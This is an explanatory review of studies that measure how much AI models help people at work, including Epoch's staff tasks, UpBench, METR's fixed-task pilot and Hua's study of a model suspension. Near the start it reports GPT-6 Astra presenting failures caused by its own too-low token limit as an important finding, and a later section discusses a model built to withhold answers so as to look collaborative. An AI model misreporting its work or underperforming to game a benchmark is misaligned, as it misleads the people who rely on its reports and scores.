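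Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October test. On average, their work met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of the six met the standard for employees.

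Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work, since a reviewer would have to reject or revise every output. By the GDPval formula, a model whose work is never good enough only wastes the reviewer's time. But a researcher might finish a flawed draft in an hour when starting from nothing would have taken a day. Epoch's score doesn't measure the time saved, which is the uplift.

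Epoch's test is better suited to finding when an employer can hand a task over completely to a model. One task, making a basic chart, has already reached that point. Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, so Epoch dropped it from the test and now partly automates that step in its own work.

### UpBench and a second try with feedback

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models first alone and then with feedback from a freelancer. The researchers work for Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and used 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had already paid for, in fields such as accounting, translation and web development. Experienced freelancers wrote a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements for each job, and a model passed only if its work met every requirement marked critical or important. When a model failed, a freelancer explained which requirements it had missed,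 and the model tried again.

| Model | Passed on the first try | Passed after feedback and another try | Failed jobs that passed on the second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The last column covers only the failed jobs that a model retried, which was most of them. Overall pass rates rose by 11 to 14 points. *Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* (Rabinovich, 2025) advertises the gain as a percentage of the model's solo pass rate. GPT-5 started at 19.6 percent, so its 14-point gain is a 71 percent increase. Upwork makes money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in the larger-sounding number.

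The feedback may not have caused the gain. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't let the models retry the same jobs without feedback, so they can't separate the effect of the freelancers' advice from the effect of a second try. Judging by the table, this seems to matter a lot. If GPT-5 had the same chance of passing every job on every try, it would pass about 20 percent of its failed jobs on a second try without advice, and it passed 19 percent with advice. Failed jobs are probably harder than average, so the pass rate without advice would be below 20 percent, but nobody knows by how much. The freelancers also based their feedback on the same checklist they then used to grade the second try.

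UpBench has no score for a person working alone either, though people can evidently do these jobs, since clients had paid freelancers for all of them. All of its experts were highly rated, so it can't show whether feedback from a more skilled person would have helped more. That comparison would help determine whether the models complement the freelancers' skill.

Yi and colleagues also give a rule for when a person's help is worth paying for. If the help raises the success rate from s₁ to s₂ and the cost from c₁ to c₂, it pays when the job is worth more than

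(c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate rose by about 11.5 percentage points. If the freelancer's time added an average of $15 to the cost of each job, the help would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $130. In the simulation, it makes sense to use the model alone for cheap jobs, a model with feedback for more valuable ones, and a person alone for the most valuable. But if most of the gain came from the second attempt rather than the feedback, a client could get much of it for almost nothing by asking the model to try again.

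### Cost, variation and simulated users

A benchmark that includes human users costs far more to run than one that tests the model alone. In CentaurEval, people with Copilot passed 31 percent of the tasks. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that from another model whose users pass 34 percent, testers would need about 3,800 attempts with each model. At CentaurEval's average of 47 minutes an attempt, each model would require about 3,000 hours of work, which would cost $150,000 at the $50 an hour METR paid in its second trial. Fewer attempts would be needed if each participant used both models, because this removes some of the variation between people.

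Large developers can easily afford tests with human participants, though universities often can't. Time may be the bigger obstacle for developers, who test many versions of a model before they release one. Kulveit and colleagues propose screening all versions with solo benchmarks, using cheaper substitutes for human teams during development, and recruiting real participants only when a model is close to release. They also suggest sharing the cost through common platforms, and note that companies already recruit participants quickly for clinical trials.

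People also vary in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues recommend the usual methods of human experiments, such as testing each person in several conditions and reporting who took part. They think researchers should start by measuring how good participants are at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann's work suggests that this is possible, though they needed many answers from each person to measure this skill well. Scores for people working alone could become harder to get because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Luo and colleagues chose students partly because students still often code without AI, for example in exams.

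A language model could simulate the user by asking questions and accepting or rejecting the answers, which would remove most of the cost. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that nobody has yet built a simulator that researchers widely trust. Kulveit and colleagues expect simulated users to show too little of people's biases, tiredness and moods, and would use them only for early screening.

Caution about simulated users seems right. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a language model built to imitate participants in psychology experiments and unrelated to centaur evaluations. They found that its behaviour differed systematically from that of real people. A model trained to work well with such a simulator might end up suited to the simulator's quirks.

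A simulator that copies people imperfectly can still be useful here if it ranks models in the same order as tests with real users would. Researchers could check this by testing several models with both simulated and real users, and repeating the check whenever models change a lot.

### Could a developer win with a model that needs more help?

A joint benchmark might tempt developers to make a model worse at working alone. In an invented example, a person without a model scores 60 on the benchmark. Model A usually solves the whole task. Model B is the same model, altered to wait for instructions at each step.

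| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 50 |
| Person and model | 85 | 84 |
| Uplift for the person | 25 | 24 |
| Gain over the model alone | 5 | 34 |
| Joint gain | 5 | 24 |

If a leaderboard ranked models by joint gain, or by how much a person adds to the model, the developer would rank higher by releasing model B, even though people get slightly worse results with it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab recommends reporting how much the model improves with human involvement. This measure is useful for understanding a model but would be a bad target to optimize.

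Ranking models by the score of the person and model together removes this temptation, because model A then wins by a point. This score is the hardest to game, but it removes most of the incentive to augment people and rewards replacing them. A model C that scored 95 both alone and with a person would beat both other models, even though its users would contribute nothing.

Publishing the solo and joint scores together, as the lab also suggests, would reduce the problem. Buyers could then see that model B scored much lower alone than model A, and ask why. Limiting human time would also help, because a model that needs constant instructions would use up that time. Testers outside the company should run the model-alone test and try hard to get the model's best performance, with someone telling it to continue whenever it stops. CentaurEval comes close to this in the arm where a researcher fixed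 only procedural failures.

A model that withholds answers isn't always worse for its users, though. The Turkish students who practised with GPT Tutor, which gave only hints, did better in the exam without AI than those who had used GPT Base. A withdrawal test can distinguish a tutor that withholds answers to help students learn from a model that withholds them to look collaborative, but a joint score can't. Kulveit and colleagues propose a first joint benchmark in which people and models work on real software problems from GitHub, separately and together, and participants are tested without AI before and after. This would measure both what participants produced with the model and whether working with it had improved their own skill.

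### What developers publish

The scores in model announcements are often for the model working alone. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. These figures don't show how long a company's staff would need to check either model's results.

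Some published figures depend on the user as well as the model. Kulveit and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the longest tasks that Claude completes successfully in real conversations. The result is joint because the user picks suitable tasks and corrects mistakes along the way. The figure can't show uplift or joint gain, because nobody assigned the tasks at random or had the same people do them without Claude. If it rises, the model may have improved, or users may have learned what to ask for.

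Tests for dangerous uses come closer to a benchmark of a person and model working together, as Kulveit and colleagues also note, because the concern is what a malicious person could do with the model's help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model in 2025, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with and without the model. A developer that recruits participants, a control group and graders for such a trial has most of what it needs to test ordinary work. It could give accountants or programmers of different skill levels a set of typical tasks, with and without the new model, and publish the results alongside the model's scores when working alone.

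## Comparing successive models by what their users achieve

A trial that compares accountants with and without a new model needs some who are willing to work without AI. METR found it increasingly hard to recruit software developers on those terms, and the same may happen in other professions as people come to depend on AI. Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to an older model or the new one, setting them the same tasks and comparing the results. Few people should refuse, because even those given the older model get a useful tool.

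The difference between two successive models is usually smaller than the difference between a model and no model, so a trial needs more participants to detect it. Suppose a model raises people's scores by 20 points and its successor adds 5 more. The number of participants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so comparing the two models takes about 16 times as many people as comparing the first model with none.

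### The "cyborg evals" proposal

*Cyborg evals*, a blog post about testing software engineers, adds another argument against a control group without AI: engineers who still agree to work unaided may no longer be typical of engineers who never had AI. In its example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 takes them 20 now because they have got used to working with AI. If an engineer with a model needs 4 hours, the model appears to make engineers twice as fast compared with 2024 and five times as fast compared with today, even though neither the model nor its user has improved.

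The post proposes comparing people who use the current model, N, with people who use the next one, N+1. Testers can also run the models alone. The invented scores below show how to read the results over four generations of a model. Each generation is tested on the same tasks with new participants, and the scale has no maximum.

| Model | Model alone | Person with the model | What the person adds |
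|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| 3 | 66 | 76 | 10 |
| 4 | 88 | 88 | 0 |

The three upgrades raise users' scores by 15, 11 and 12 points, but the model's score on its own rises about twice as fast. Model 2 alone scores 45, which is less than people scored with model 1. Model 3 alone scores 66, slightly more than people scored with model 2. An employer who was satisfied with the work people did using model 2 could now get it from model 3 without a person, which puts the person's contribution to this kind of task in doubt. A person still adds 10 points to model 3 but adds nothing to model 4.

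Someone who plotted the first three values in the last column could have predicted the zero, and the post suggests forecasting full automation of a field in this way. But three points are a weak basis for a forecast. Even in chess, where the results are clear wins and losses, the post treats it as disputed whether people still improved on the programs from 2010 to 2017.

A test with a maximum score would also make the two curves meet, whether or not people still mattered, because neither curve could rise past the maximum. The post therefore recommends tasks with a wide range of possible results, such as making a program run faster or earning money in a simulated business. It also recommends tasks that are easy for a person and a model together but hard for the model alone. Choosing tasks this way is riskier because it builds a human contribution into the test, as CentaurEval's task selection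 did.

What counts as "the model alone" is partly a matter of judgment, as the post acknowledges. In one of its examples, an Anthropic project, a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The engineer mostly let the agents work on their own, but had first built custom software for them to work in. The post compares this with the work of Paul Biggar, a compiler specialist who used Claude Code to build a compiler for a different language in one to two weeks and thought it would have taken at least two years unaided. According to the post, the costs of the two projects show signs of synergy, but the compilers were different, and the two years are Biggar's own estimate.

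### METR's pilot with one fixed task

METR compared two models in a pilot published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants had the same task, to speed up a script for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing AI model). METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, or Opus 4.6, from February, and gave them eight hours of active human time.

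People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This way of measuring a speed-up has an advantage over measuring how much better the final script was, because hours are comparable across tasks. But the two measures can differ widely. Suppose the script takes 60 minutes to run at the start, and users of the older model cut that to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. Users of the newer model reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, then find little else to improve and finish at 18. They reached 20 minutes 1.8 times as fast, but their final script is only 2 minutes faster. If they had instead found a trick that cut the run time to 5 minutes, the speed-up would still be 1.8, because it doesn't count anything after the first 4.4 hours.

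Using a fixed task avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second developer trial, in which participants held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, but it makes the result depend heavily on the task chosen. Speeding up a script suits an AI agent because the agent can make a change, time the script and try again without asking anyone. People might gain less from the same upgrade on work with vaguer goals. The measured time also includes only the person's active hours, so a model that can work unattended for longer looks better even if it uses much more computing power.

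The speed-up doesn't show how much of the work the people did. If Fable 5 could match the older model's eight-hour result without help, the 4.4 hours would be weak evidence about the value of a researcher's time. METR presents the study as a pilot of the method and warns that its research notes are unpolished and less reviewed than its other research. The 1.8 figure is best treated as a first estimate for one task.

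### When developers lost the newer model

A government order allowed a similar comparison in people's ordinary work. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but three days later a US export control directive forced it to withdraw the model from all customers. Access returned on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during those first three days. Most of them moved to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, compared with 80 percent for Fable 5.

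Claude Code adds a line naming the model to the code it helps to write, so Hua could often tell which model a developer had used for a GitHub pull request. Fable 5's share of these developers' labelled pull requests fell from 82 percent to under 1 percent during the suspension, and recovered to only 27 percent in the two weeks after access returned.

Hua's control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. As in a staggered rollout comparison, the method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Fable 5. The outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. It was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had Fable 5 than when they didn't (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers who had Fable 5 didn't use it for everything, so Hua also estimated its effect on the pull requests that did use it, at 2.7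 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

Hua checked the method by comparing the suspension with the two weeks before the release. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should have been about zero. It was 2.6 points, which could be chance but is larger than the main estimate. The suspension data could therefore have revealed a large effect on merging, but not one of a point or two.

The suspension is more informative than most observational data because the developers didn't choose it. To produce the same pattern, another cause would have had to affect only users of Fable 5, begin on 12 June and end on 1 July. Hua could also observe people doing work they had chosen themselves, which METR's fixed task rules out. But the comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed with the model, including its speed and usage limits.

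The merge rate is a poor measure of how much a model helps. These developers merged 93 percent of their pull requests before Fable 5 existed, so the rate could rise by 7 points at most. Hua examined 2,019 pull requests more closely and found that in 95 percent of merges, the author had merged their own pull request, usually within half an hour. In 90 percent of the sample, nobody else had approved the change, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied.

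Hua also measured outcomes that had more room to change. The developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 after access returned. When six other Claude model upgrades came out in 2026, developers who switched merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9 to +10.2 percent. The developers chose whether to switch, and the data cover only the first week with the new model. Still, the data make a big early jump in merged pull requests unlikely.

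This evidence does not fully support the title of Hua's paper. These data would not show whether a developer finished the same five pull requests faster or wrote better code in them.

Hua suggests that the older model could already do the tasks that developers usually hand over, so a better one had little to add. After the upgrades, pull request descriptions didn't get longer, and the share of pull requests that added new features didn't change, so developers apparently didn't start giving the new models harder work. The benchmark may also reward the wrong things. In a research note from March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark.

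METR's speed-up of 1.8 and Hua's near-zero effect can both be right. A script can usually be made faster, so a stronger model has room to help, but Fable 5 can't improve on a routine fix that Opus 4.8 already gets right. METR's control group also had an older model than the one Hua's developers fell back on. Hua cites an experiment by Merali that found a smaller speed-up than METR's. In that experiment, each year of model progress cut the time people needed for set tasks in consulting, data analysis and management by about 8 percent.

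### Problems that people who run these trials report

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run trials of how access to a language model affects human performance. Nearly all of the trials compared people who had a model with people who didn't, but several of the problems the interviewees described also affect comparisons between two models.

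Models can change during a trial without the researchers knowing. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept. A new model may also sometimes fall back to the old one, which could blur a comparison between the two. According to Hua, one in five runs of Fable 5 on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. In a trial of those two models, some people in the Fable 5 group would at times be using the control group's model. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version throughout a study, which researchers can't arrange alone.

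Users also get better at working with AI over time. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first and more after six months of learning to use it. People used to the old model may likewise need time to get the best from a new one, so a trial in the new model's first week could understate its benefit. Testers also need to study users of the old and new models at the same time, because this year's users of a new model will have had more practice with AI than last year's users of the old one.

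This makes the method expensive. One interviewee pointed out that researchers can't just rerun a human trial when a reviewer asks about another model, because they need new participants. By the time METR published its pilot, Anthropic had released four versions of Opus newer than the one in the trial. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that organisations share libraries of tasks to spread the cost. They also suggested using companies' staged product releases. If a developer chose at random which customers got a new model first, the customers still waiting would serve as a control group at little extra cost, and the comparison wouldn't depend on parallel trends.

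Comparing two models makes it easier to control for participants' expectations, which can affect how well they work. In a comparison of AI with no AI, participants always know which group they are in. Testers comparing two models can put both behind the same interface and not reveal which is which, though experienced users might recognise a model from its style. Cheating may be harder to spot, because both models produce AI-written text. If someone in the older model's group secretly uses the newer one, testers can't detect this just by looking for AI-written text. Interviewees recommended monitoring what participants use, lending them restricted laptops, or letting them admit to cheating afterwards without a penalty.

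### Faster users and the value of their skill

A newer model can produce better results than an older one even if people would do better without either. On BCG's brand case, GPT-4 without prompt training lowered the share of correct recommendations from 84 to 71 percent. If a successor raised it to 78 percent, a trial comparing the two models would show a 7-point improvement, even though the consultants would still do better without AI. The trial also wouldn't detect a loss of skill in both groups unless it ended with a withdrawal test.

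A speed-up also doesn't show whether the user's skill has become more valuable. In the invented example below, a novice finishes one task a day with the older model and an expert finishes two. The example then gives three ways the newer model could make them 1.8 times as fast on average.

| | Novice's tasks a day | Expert's tasks a day | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 | 2 | 1 |
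| Newer model, both 1.8 times as fast | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Newer model, novice 2.4 times as fast, expert 1.2 times | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Newer model, novice 1.2 times as fast, expert 2.4 times | 1.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

By the cross-effect test, the newer model complements the expert's skill in the first and third cases and substitutes for it in the second, where the expert's lead disappears. These cases can't be distinguished by an average speed-up.

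Testers could separate them by measuring people's skill beforehand and randomly assigning both novices and experts to each model. This would test how a *better* model changes the value of skill more directly than most trials with a no-AI group, which compare a model with no AI. It would also need many more participants, because the usual fourfold increase for measuring a change in the skill gap comes on top of the increase needed to compare any two similar models.
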